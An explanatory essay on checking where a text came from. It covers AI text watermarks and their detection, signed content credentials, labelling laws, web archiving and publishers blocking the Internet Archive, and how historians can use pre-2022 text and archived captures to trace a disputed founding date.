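A historian who finds the date 1851 on a travel site may want to know whether a person or a model wrote the page. Provenance is a checkable record of who or what produced a text, when, and how it changed afterwards. There are three main ways to supply one: a model can leave a watermark, which is a statistical signal in its choice of words; a company can attach a signed record to a file; or a person or institution can offer proof that a text is theirs.

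| Approach | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open | If someone copies the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | One company's model probably chose many of the words | Who supplied the facts, and who edited the result | The mark goes with them |
| Signed record | The holder of a certain key signed this exact file | Whether the signer's statements are true | The record usually stays behind |
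| Proof of human or institutional origin | A known person or institution vouches for the text | Whether they used a model | The proof usually stays behind |

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that newer ones have partly replaced but that is still the easiest to follow. The watermark acts after the model has scored every possible next token and before it picks one:

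1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list". Different preceding tokens give a different list.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual.

If one token is much more likely than the rest, the model still picks it without the bonus. When several tokens are plausible, the model picks green ones more often than chance. People who don't have the key use green tokens at a rate of about γ.

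A checker needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the list at each position, counts g green tokens among T, and computes how many standard deviations the count lies above chance:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25, and the checker counts 90 green ones. The expected count by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. So z is 40 ÷ 6.12, or about 6.5. If each token in a human-written passage had an independent 25% chance of being green, fewer than one such passage in a billion would contain 90.

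Short passages give weaker evidence, because z grows with the square root of the length. If the same 45% of tokens are green, z is 3.3 for 50 tokens and 2.1 for 20. A larger bonus would make the mark detectable in shorter texts, but would also push the model further from the words it would otherwise have chosen.

Editing weakens the mark because replacing a token removes that token's evidence and also changes the green list for the tokens after it. Suppose an editor replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens. If each list depends on one preceding token, an original token still counts only if it and the one before it both remain. The probability of that is 0.75², or 56%, so the expected z falls from 6.5 to 3.7. If each list depends on four preceding tokens, the probability is 0.75⁵, or 24%, and z falls to about 1.6, which roughly 6% of human-written passages would reach by chance. Designers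 accept some of this fragility because using more preceding tokens makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out and forge.

### SynthID-Text

The green bonus makes a model use some words more than it otherwise would. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, is designed to change only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are effectively random, but anyone who knows the digits can recognise them afterwards.

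In the simplest version, the model draws two candidates for the next token from its probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, which is 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring candidate wins, with ties settled at random. The full method is a knockout tournament with more candidates and new scores in every round. A checker with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and looks for an average above 0.5, the average expected by chance.

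Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. The two draws differ half the time, and the winner then has a 3/4 chance of scoring 1, compared with 1/2 when they match, so the expected score is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the draws almost never differ and the expected score is 0.505. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one second word is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Dates and names also leave little choice of words, so a checker can at best show that a model wrote the prose around them.

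### Who marks text now

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have used a version of SynthID-Text to watermark their text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including older ones. The mark may be unreliable for six of these models if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

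OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks, using a method called textGrain (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, though developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software can turn it on. A travel company in Ohio that asks ChatGPT for a town history would therefore normally get unmarked text, while the same request to Claude would produce marked text.

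In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a company representative first said that text from the developer service had no watermark, then corrected this and confirmed that it did. Google does not publish when each model began watermarking text, so a historian can't tell from what point a Gemini text should contain a watermark.

OpenAI published test results for a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake. It found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where wording is less flexible. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

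Few people can run such a check. OpenAI gives access to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and the examples it gives do not include libraries or archives. Google has no public tool for checking text from its hosted models. Archives face a lasting problem because the watermark in a text stored in 2026 will be readable in 2046 only if someone still has the key or a working detector.

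Outsiders also struggle to verify that a company marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude for a watermark in September 2026 without the key. The model wrote a string of digits and then chose one of four fruits. If the text were watermarked, the digits should tilt the choice in a consistent direction. Ten versions of the test found no such tilt in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked.

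The failure may occur because SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked when the same few preceding tokens have appeared before. If a company's software counts the user's prompt as part of that history, a model that copies digits from the prompt will produce unmarked text in the part of the output being tested.

Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble the number itself. Fable's choice of fruit now varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under rules set in advance. A model from another company, which had no watermark, also varied by 59 points in a similar test. After Anthropic added watermarks to the two Claude models, one of them varied as much as Fable.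 The watermark is therefore the most likely cause, but no one without the key can be sure.

### Why a missing mark does not show human authorship

A text without a detectable mark may still come from a model. It may be too short to carry a detectable mark, or someone may have rewritten it or translated it with other software. The model's maker may add no mark, or may have started only after the text was generated. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can usually switch off a watermark that is added as the model chooses words. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, suggests that developers of these models build the mark into the parameters instead, though users could still remove it by retraining them.

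Failing to find a mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a passage. Suppose models wrote half the passages in a collection, 30% of those passages carry a mark, and the checker finds 80% of the marks. The checker will detect 24% of the generated passages. The chance that a model wrote a passage with no detected mark falls only from 50% to 43%.

Detectors such as Pangram don't need a watermark key, so people can try them on text from any model, including text from 2023. Each watermark key covers only one company's models. But a watermark's false-alarm rate depends mostly on chance, because human writers don't know the key, while a detector's rate varies with the kind of writing.

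Anthropic accepts that a positive result for its watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Puccetti describes a trade-off between making a mark survive editing and making it impossible to forge. For example, if someone takes a correct history of Orrin Falls that Claude wrote and changes only 1868 to 1851, the mark survives and the false date appears to come from Claude.

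Watermarks could still help with the training problem. A developer can use its own key to find much of its models' marked output in a web crawl and leave it out of the next corpus. This is less likely to discard unusual human writing than using a general AI-text detector. To remove rivals' text, the developer would need access to their watermark detectors, and no one can add marks to the generated pages already stored from 2023 to 2025.

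Puccetti proposes a central service so that people would not have to ask each company separately. A user would submit a text, and the service would look for a signed record. If it found none, it would send the text to every participating company's detector. The scheme depends on companies agreeing to take part.

### Signed records

Content credentials follow an open standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software use it too. A credential is a small record that accompanies a file, and it works as follows:

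1. Software writes down facts about the file, such as which program made it and what edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content changes, and adds it to the record.
3. The signer signs the record with a private key. A certificate links the matching public key to the signer's name.
4. A reader's software checks the signature with the public key, computes the hash again and compares the two.

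If someone alters the content, the hashes no longer match, and altering the record makes the signature fail verification. The signer can still make a false statement in a valid record.

Plain text has no place for a separate record of its origin. A reader who copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into a Wikipedia article copies the characters but not the credential. Puccetti calls signed metadata fully reliable but notes that it needs richer file formats and is easy to remove. OpenAI therefore gives its images both a credential, which can carry more detail, and a watermark, which is more likely to survive a screenshot. Anthropic uses credentials for files such as images and watermarks for text.

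Recent versions of the C2PA standard also describe how to store a record in plain text as invisible characters. These can survive copying and pasting, but many programs strip them out, and quoting only part of the text breaks the match with the hash. An archivist who stores a signed PDF exactly as the publisher issued it preserves its credential, but the credential is lost when the words are extracted to make a training corpus.

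### Proof of human or institutional origin

Dolezal and colleagues doubt that laws relying on later detection or easily circumvented watermarks will be enough. They suggest proving human origin cryptographically, with standards similar to C2PA, and adjusting search engines to favor text that carries this proof. Honest writers would want to keep the proof, so the system would not need to prevent its removal.

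Several methods can help show where a text came from, but none of those described here proves that a person wrote it unaided. A newspaper can digitally sign its articles, which shows that it vouches for those exact words but not that its reporters wrote them without help. A "personhood credential" could show that an account belongs to a real person without naming them, but that person could paste in a chatbot's answer. Grammarly Authorship, a writing tool, records which passages a writer typed and which they pasted, so retyping generated text defeats it. Since 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors register books as "Human Authored", but it relies on their word.

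For historians, an accountable source may matter more than a human one. The 1868 minutes are good evidence because the people at the meeting had them made at the time. A county archive that signed a scan of them would vouch for where the scan came from, and others could check that claim. A missing signature would mean little, though, because almost everything people wrote before the 2020s lacks one.

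### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act expressly covers text, as Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* adds that, under European Commission guidelines from July 2026, providers must do both to comply. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. In a study the Commission paid for, Puccetti found no single method that met all the requirements.

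These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems already on the market no extra time to add marks, but lawmakers later gave them until 2 December (*EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out practical steps for complying. According to Anthropic, it has around 190 signatories.

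Readers cannot see a machine-readable mark, but the Act separately requires organisations to disclose generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* notes that ordinary marketing does not automatically count as a matter of public interest. A travel site's town history would therefore probably need no visible label, and neither would a newspaper story that an editor had checked.

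China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and also cover text. Services such as chatbots and writing tools must show a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point within the text, or beside it on the screen. If users can copy or export the text, the file must include the notice. Files must also carry hidden metadata that identifies the provider. A user may request output without the visible notice, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

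California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment delayed its effective date from January to August 2026.

| Law | Is text covered? | Would a label survive into an archive? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | A watermark would stay in the words, but reading it takes the company's key or detector. A visible label survives only if the archive keeps that part of the page |
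| China's labelling measures | Yes | A notice within the text would survive unless someone deletes it. Metadata is lost when only the words are copied |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | There is no required label to preserve |

China's visible notice is the simplest of these for a future historian, who could read it without any company's help. It is also the easiest to remove, since anyone can delete a sentence. The Chinese measures do forbid removing it maliciously.

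### Objections and replies

Some writers object to any change in their words for the sake of a hidden mark. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a tool should not give up "an iota" of clarity or quality for one. Anthropic replies that its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites a Google DeepMind trial in which Gemini users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Both companies were testing their own methods. Desyatirikov cites independent studies in which other watermarks made models worse at some tasks, so the effect on quality probably depends on the method and its strength.

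Privacy is a more serious concern for authors who need to stay anonymous. Puccetti notes that some techniques can hide longer messages in a text, which could in principle include a user's identity. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Desyatirikov's difficulties suggest that outsiders would struggle to check these assurances. Proof of human origin could be riskier for a dissident than a watermark, because someone has to verify the author, even if readers never see the name.

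Practical Ecommerce warns that machine-detectable text could let governments or platforms segregate and censor writing because of how people produced it. Restricting access to detectors reduces that risk, but it also prevents a local historian from checking a suspicious page. Publishing a detector would let more people check a text, but anyone who wanted to hide a model's involvement could use it to test reworded versions until the mark was no longer detectable.

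The rules also burden small firms. A business that builds a product on another company's model can count as the product's provider and have to meet the marking duty itself. On Google's forum, the developer of a small game and the provider of a WhatsApp assistant for Spanish restaurants both asked for documents to show that their text was marked. The Commission's guidelines let such firms rely on the model's own watermark, which removes most of the technical work. But a way to detect the watermark must also be available, and Google had no public detection tool to offer them. Small publishers would face a similar problem if search engines began to favour signed pages. A local newspaper without the staff to manage certificates could lose readers to a content farm that signed its pages, unless the newspaper's web host did the signing.

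The last objection is that a mark could discredit people who used a model only for help. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who has Claude clean up a human-drafted press release. Anthropic answers that light proofreading changes very few words, perhaps too few to detect. The AI Act also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, though Puccetti points out that the Act does not define such assistance.

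A translation made by a language model carries the model's mark, because the model chooses every word. If a Ukrainian historian spends years in an archive researching a town and then has Claude translate the resulting article into English, the translation will be marked, just like a history of the same town that a careless site asks Claude to write. An editor who rejected both because of the mark would lose the archival research along with the unsupported summary. The historian would therefore do well to publish the original alongside the translation and cite the documents it is based on.

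## Preserving records that later readers can check

A historian needs a stored copy of an unsigned, unwatermarked text, and a reason to trust that copy, to find out what the text originally said or whether it is older than language models.

Later readers often have no copy to check. The Internet Archive's online Q&A about publishers that block it, last updated in June 2026, cites a Pew finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. About a quarter of the pages Pew sampled from that decade had vanished. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, found that the Wayback Machine had kept roughly 15% of the vanished pages. These figures imply that about a fifth of the decade's pages are neither online nor in the Wayback Machine.

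### What makes a copy good evidence

Many web archives use a format called WARC, which stores each page's address with the server's response and the time a crawler fetched it, as *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026) explains. The capture date proves that the text existed by then. It doesn't show whether the text is true, and it doesn't show when someone wrote it, because a crawler may reach a page years after it was published.

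A capture date means little if someone could have edited the file afterwards. A cryptographic hash, a code computed from the file's contents, can rule out such edits. Content credentials also use hashes to reveal changes. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as the original.

A hash only shows that a file has stayed the same since someone computed the hash. Anyone who can replace the file can also replace a hash stored next to it, so a copy of the hash has to be kept somewhere the file's owner can't change it. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a weekly code in the *New York Times*. It computed the code from the hashes of all the documents its customers had registered. A forger who wanted to backdate a document would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

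Most of a paper record's history happens before anyone computes a hash of it, so archivists rely on a chain of custody, a list of everyone who has held the record, when they held it and what they did to it. The chain for the founding minutes of Orrin Falls, the invented town, might run from the clerk who wrote them to the county archive, and then to the firm that scanned them. A gap in the chain leaves a period that nobody can vouch for, though it doesn't prove tampering.

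Copies held by independent bodies protect against a dishonest or unlucky custodian. If you save a page only on your own computer, other people can't confirm that you haven't changed it. A forger has to alter both copies of a file held by two unrelated libraries, because a difference between them would reveal the change. A third copy can help show which one is original. Some research libraries use LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system in which their computers compare copies and repair damaged ones.

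Records are safer when copies are kept under different governments and on different systems. The Hong Kong news site Stand News shut down after a police raid on 29 December 2021, and a closure notice replaced its main site. Shortly before that, someone had submitted a list of its pages for archiving, though the crawlers may not have captured every page. Readers in mainland China probably can't open any copies in the Wayback Machine, which was blocked there in the latest conclusive test, on 7 November 2026. Archives are also vulnerable to accidents and attacks. A cyberattack in October 2024 took the Wayback Machine offline for several days, and one on the British Library a year earlier made the UK Web Archive unavailable for more than a year.

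### Checking one disputed sentence

Suppose the website of the Orrin Falls historical society gives 1851 as the founding date. The newspaper that ran the anniversary story on 14 June 2026 says it took the date from that page. A reader could check this as follows:

1. Copy the sentence and the page's address. Submit the address to Save Page Now, the Wayback Machine's tool for saving a page on request, in case the society changes the page again.
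2. Look up the address in the Wayback Machine and open the captures on either side of 14 June. The one from 9 February gives 1868, and the one from 20 August gives 1851.
3. Check the time of each capture, which is a 14-digit number in its address. Images and other parts of a page may come from different days, so make sure the sentence is in the page's own text.
4. Look for copies held elsewhere. Common Crawl has one from 11 July that still gives 1868.
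5. Write down the addresses, times and hashes so that someone else can repeat the check.

Unless the society changed the date more than once, it switched to 1851 between 11 July and 20 August, after the newspaper story. So the newspaper can't have taken the date from the society, which may well have copied it from the newspaper. Readers can detect the circular sourcing from the captures, but they still need the minutes to establish when the town was founded.

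A web archive can display a page differently from the version it stored. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed that outsiders could change how some Wayback Machine captures appeared without breaking into the Internet Archive. An old capture might load a script from a domain that had since expired. Anyone who then registered that domain could supply a new script that changed the page on the reader's screen. The stored file stayed the same, so a careful reader could inspect it to detect the change.

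Dated captures also help readers check respected sources. In March 2016 the *New York Times* changed the headline of an online article about Bernie Sanders's record in Congress and added more critical passages without telling readers. Its public editor, Margaret Sullivan, criticised the changes. Fortune (2026) points out that publishers can archive their own work, but a third party's copy is harder to corrupt.

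### News publishers and the Internet Archive

Many publishers no longer want the Internet Archive to make third-party copies of their pages. A site owner can list bots to exclude in a public file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. The Intercept (2023) found that the *Times* had used this file to exclude a bot called ia_archiver from its whole site, though that bot's connection to the Archive was not straightforward. At the end of 2025 the *Times* added archive.org_bot, one of the Archive's own crawlers, to the file. It also uses a "hard block", which refuses the crawler's requests even if the crawler ignores robots.txt.

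In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of four bots associated with the Internet Archive. By May it had found 382 such sites, of which 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States, as Deck and Tameez (2026) report in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*. Many of these sites belonged to five of the seven largest American publishers of local news. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, some were European, but none were German.

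The increase of 141 partly reflects a wider search, since the May analysis added more bot names and sites outside the original list. One company, USA Today Co., owned most of the 241 sites in the January count, so the count represents far fewer separate decisions. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says it doesn't use one of the bots that Nieman Lab counted, so sites that try to keep the Archive out by disallowing only that bot may not be succeeding. A separate count of 23 major news sites, in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), relied on another bot name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use.

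Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive without paying. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a *Times* spokesperson who said the Wayback Machine gives AI companies "unfettered access" to the newspaper's content. Robert Hahn of the *Guardian* was more worried about the Archive's API, which lets programs request data in bulk. In Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, he calls the API an obvious target and the Wayback Machine "less risky". Publishers could lose money, because some AI companies now pay for news. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, is worth more than $250 million.

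No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. But *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025) reports that Reddit, the discussion site, said it had caught AI companies scraping its pages this way. Reddit now lets the Archive save little more than its home page. In 2023 the *Washington Post* also found the Wayback Machine's address among the 200 most common sources in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. That training set came from Common Crawl, so archived pages can reach models even if no AI company takes them from the Archive directly.

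In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" and says the Archive limits how fast anyone can download and watches for scraping. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that the Archive also prevents bulk downloads of some sites' material. In Graham's view, any danger comes from how people get material out of the Archive, which the Archive controls, and not from its crawlers saving pages.

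The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thinks publishers have a real dispute with AI companies but are punishing the wrong party by blocking nonprofit archivists. It also thinks there is a strong case that training on copyrighted text is legal, a view most of these publishers would reject. More than 200 journalists signed a statement supporting the Archive. One of them, B.J. Mendelson, covers part of New York State where many newspapers have closed, and relies on archived copies of their stories. Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) describes a larger public petition. Even the *Times* benefits from the Archive. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the paper saying that the Wayback Machine had *Times* material the paper couldn't find in its own archives.

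There seems to have been no general settlement since May, and no newer count of sites that block the Archive, but publishers' restrictions on bots in general have kept growing. Deck and Tameez's *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (2026) reports that the *Journal*'s owner now bars all bots from its consumer news sites unless it has approved them. The *Journal*'s list of approved bots has more than 60 names, including three from OpenAI. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites have a similar default. Under such a rule, an archive has to get permission from each publisher, and a small library may not have the staff to ask.

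The *Guardian* comes closest to a compromise. It still lets the Internet Archive's crawler save its articles, but it worked with the Archive to remove them from the API and from the Wayback Machine's public lookup, so the public can't easily find them. A Techdirt reader suggested going further, with a private feed that the Archive would store now and open to researchers later. Both arrangements preserve the evidence, but nobody outside the Archive can use it to check a story in the meantime.

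A site's robots.txt file lists bots but can't control what happens to a stored page later. A technical standard could help if it let sites allow storage but refuse AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been discussing ways to express such preferences. In Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, Tori Noble warns that some companies are trying to build their business models into these standards. Noble worries that rules meant for AI companies could also restrict archivists, journalists and watchdog groups.

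### How blocking changes the later record

When websites block an archive's crawler, the archive loses some kinds of pages more than others. In a hypothetical example, 100 web pages mention Orrin Falls in 2026: 40 news reports, 30 generated pages and 30 of other kinds. If the sites with 30 of the news reports block the crawler, the archive saves only 70 pages. Blocking alone raises the share of generated pages in the archive from 30% to 43% and lowers the share of news reports from 40% to 14%.

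The real web may be moving in this direction. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 sites known for misinformation, and found that 60% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt. The study covered the bots of AI companies and Common Crawl, not the Archive's, but many publishers block both. L4N14KE4's *AI Scraping Concerns Put the Web Archive at Risk*, a student's summary of the January count, reports that 240 of the 241 sites that disallowed the Archive's bots also disallowed Common Crawl.

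The *Times* and the *Guardian* keep their own archives and also appear in print, and libraries hold copies. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, therefore goes too far when he concludes that future historians will have the conspiracy sites and content farms of 2025 but not these two papers. His conclusion is more plausible for local papers that publish mainly online, whose owners may have the only full copy. Salon, an American online magazine, announced in November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. More than 250,000 of its articles are in the Wayback Machine because the Internet Archive had been saving them for nearly three decades. If a local site that blocks the Internet Archive closes, there may be nothing to recover.

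Some blocks also hide earlier captures. Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register*, a USA Today Co. newspaper, in the Wayback Machine gets a notice that the address has been excluded. Historians can no longer consult the paper's captures there, including those made before ChatGPT's release.

Blocked newspapers also contain some generated text. Russell and colleagues found it more often in small American papers than in large ones. An archive that loses the small papers therefore loses some generated articles, but it also loses reporting from council meetings and courtrooms, which no model could have produced by itself.

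### Text from before late 2022

Several researchers and archivists want to set aside text from before ChatGPT as a reference. They often compare it to low-background steel. After 1945, nuclear tests put radioactive particles into the air, and steelmakers blew that air through molten metal, which made the steel slightly radioactive. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore used older metal, some of it from German warships sunk at Scapa Flow in Scotland in 1919. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website, named after this steel, that lists collections of text and images from before the spread of generative AI.

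Radiation in the air fell after most countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, and ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most purposes. But waiting will not make the web clean again in the same way, because generated text doesn't decay.

Much of the old text is wrong, and machines wrote some of it. It includes the Wikipedia articles on towns created by the bot rambot, machine translations, and the made-up nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati. It is valuable because very little of it comes from language models. Researchers can use it to test detectors and slow model collapse, and historians can use it to see whether a claim was circulating before a model could have invented it.

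Wikipedia's dumps are especially useful because anyone can use one with the full edit history to rebuild most articles as they stood on 29 November 2022, the day before ChatGPT's release. Someone also has to keep the dumps from 2022, because later ones lack pages that have since been deleted.

Library books reach much further back. In 2025 Harvard's library released *Institutional Books 1.0*, a set of 983,004 scanned volumes with about 242 billion tokens. Legal deposit laws cover still more material. They require publishers to give national libraries a copy of what they publish, and in some countries, including France and the United Kingdom, they also let the libraries collect websites. French law doesn't require the site owner's permission, so a national library there can save pages that an American nonprofit might have to omit.

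| Stock | Evidence of date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl collections up to 2022 | Time of each fetch | Much of the web, including most pages behind paywalls |
| Wikipedia dumps from 2022 | Time of each edit | Subjects that editors had neglected |
| Scanned library books | Publication date | Most books still in copyright |
| Legal deposit | Publication, receipt or capture date | Easy access, since readers must often visit the library |

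### Models trained only on old text

*TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a language model with 1.2 billion parameters trained entirely on texts dated 1800 to 1875. The training data consisted of 136,302 documents from the Internet Archive, mostly British, with about 16 billion words. A current commercial model can include modern ideas when asked to write as a Victorian. TimeCapsule had no training text about aeroplanes or electronic computers, and its output described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

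Grigorian and Yaghoobian treat such answers as clues to how nineteenth-century writers connected ideas, not as errors. They also measured word associations directly and found that "time" and "factory" were linked 2.1 times as strongly in TimeCapsule as in a modern model, which fits the spread of industrial working hours. TimeCapsule's perplexity on Victorian prose held back from training was 45% lower than GPT-2's. Larger modern models still predicted the prose better because they had learned from far more text.

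A model like this is a tool for studying a collection and can't replace the documents. Parliamentary and legal papers make up 37% of TimeCapsule's corpus, and masculine pronouns are five times as common as feminine ones. A historian might use it to explore how officials wrote about factories, but would learn much less about what women working in them thought. It would also be a poor source on the founding of Orrin Falls in 1868. That year falls within its range, but few of its documents are American, and it could still produce a fluent answer.

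Models trained only on old text avoid learning from AI-generated text, but they could also add more of it to the archive. In a small test, two humanities scholars each mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for AI-generated text. Two readers are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that style alone won't separate real documents from generated ones. If someone posts a convincing "letter from 1867" written by such a model, a later crawler may store it among real letters. Readers could then identify it only by tracing its chain of custody or finding that it has none.

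### Whether archives should keep generated text

Archivists also have to decide whether to keep today's AI-generated pages. Excluding them would save storage and staff time, and fewer readers would mistake them for independent sources. But archives would have to rely on detectors to identify them, and could lose many human-written pages that the detectors wrongly flag, especially pages from communities that write in two languages.

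Generated pages are also evidence of their time. Someone who studies 2026 will want to know what people read, including the careless town histories. The travel company's page is unreliable on the founding of Orrin Falls, but it is the best source for how the date 1851 began to spread. If every archive had excluded it, a historian could trace the date back only as far as the newspaper.

Keeping such pages with labels therefore seems better than excluding them, at least for a sample. A useful label would separate facts from guesses. For the travel page, it might give the capture date, the publisher, any statement about AI use, and each detector's name, version, test date and score. An entry such as "Open Pangram, score 0.94, tested March 2026" will remain true even if better detectors later show that the label "written by AI" would have been wrong. An archive can also keep generated pages but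 leave them out of its default search results and any training corpus it offers.

Official guidance mostly concerns records that public offices create with AI. The National Archives of Australia, in *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, treats these as government records that agencies must manage like any others. This makes sense because a model's draft of a letter refusing someone a benefit is part of how the office reached its decision, even if the draft is wrong.

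Under ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, a record should be authentic, reliable, complete and unaltered, and usable. An authentic record is what it purports to be, which does not require a human author. A generated summary can be authentic if an agency files it as a generated summary, but not if the agency files it as an official's own notes of a meeting. Archivists in InterPARES Trust AI, an international research project, use the word "paradata" for information about the tools and procedures behind a record. For a generated summary, that could include the model's name and version, the prompt and the name of the person who checked it.

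A web archive still has to decide how many content farms to save. National libraries have never been able to keep every web page, and they already choose between broad crawls and selected sites. A modest random sample of generated pages would probably serve historians better than a complete collection or none, provided the archive records how it drew the sample.

### Costs and objections

Copyright limits what a reference stock can contain. The books Harvard released are mostly out of copyright, which in the United States usually means they were published before about 1930, so such a stock is weak on most of the twentieth century. The Internet Archive removed more than 500,000 books from its lending library after publishers sued, and lost its appeal in 2024. But a library can help readers check a claim without giving them the book. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, lets researchers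 run programs over copyrighted volumes without reading or downloading the text. A similar service could report whether a date appears in any book from before 2022, and on which page.

Privacy is hard to reconcile with permanent storage. Old crawls contain addresses, forum posts by teenagers, and accusations that courts later rejected. European data protection law gives people a right to have some personal data erased, with an exception for archiving in the public interest. An archive can restrict access to a sensitive page or remove a name from its search index. If it deletes the page from one copy of a crawl file, that copy's hash will no longer match the others, so the archive should record what it removed and why.

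Funding has to continue for as long as anyone may need the records, because archives have to keep replacing disks, converting old formats, comparing copies and answering questions. Donors tend to prefer new projects. Duplicate copies look wasteful, but they preserve the record if one copy is lost. Independent institutions can reduce the cost by agreeing which of them will keep which material, as long as more than one institution keeps each item.

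A stock of text that ends in 2022 can't be used to establish what happened in 2025, and a model trained only on it would have no information about later years. The stock also lacks whatever wasn't online by then. Greenlandic has little old text online, and no web crawl from 2022 contains the Orrin Falls minutes if nobody had scanned them. Scanning paper records and interviewing people who remember events would add new evidence that doesn't depend on generated text. For small places and small languages, this work is probably more useful than another copy of English Wikipedia.

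The last objection is that companies that already have old text gain an advantage. A laboratory that crawled the web before 2022 still holds pages that their owners have since deleted or blocked. A new competitor finds more sites closed to crawlers and may be unable to pay for licences. Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge and colleagues have argued that access to human-written data is becoming a competition problem for this reason.

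Common Crawl's old collections reduce the advantage because anyone can download them. A public reference collection could reduce it further, but a single one would give whoever ran it power over which records counted as uncontaminated. Several libraries could instead hold the same files and publish their hashes, so that a newcomer, a historian or a rival government could confirm that nobody had changed the files.
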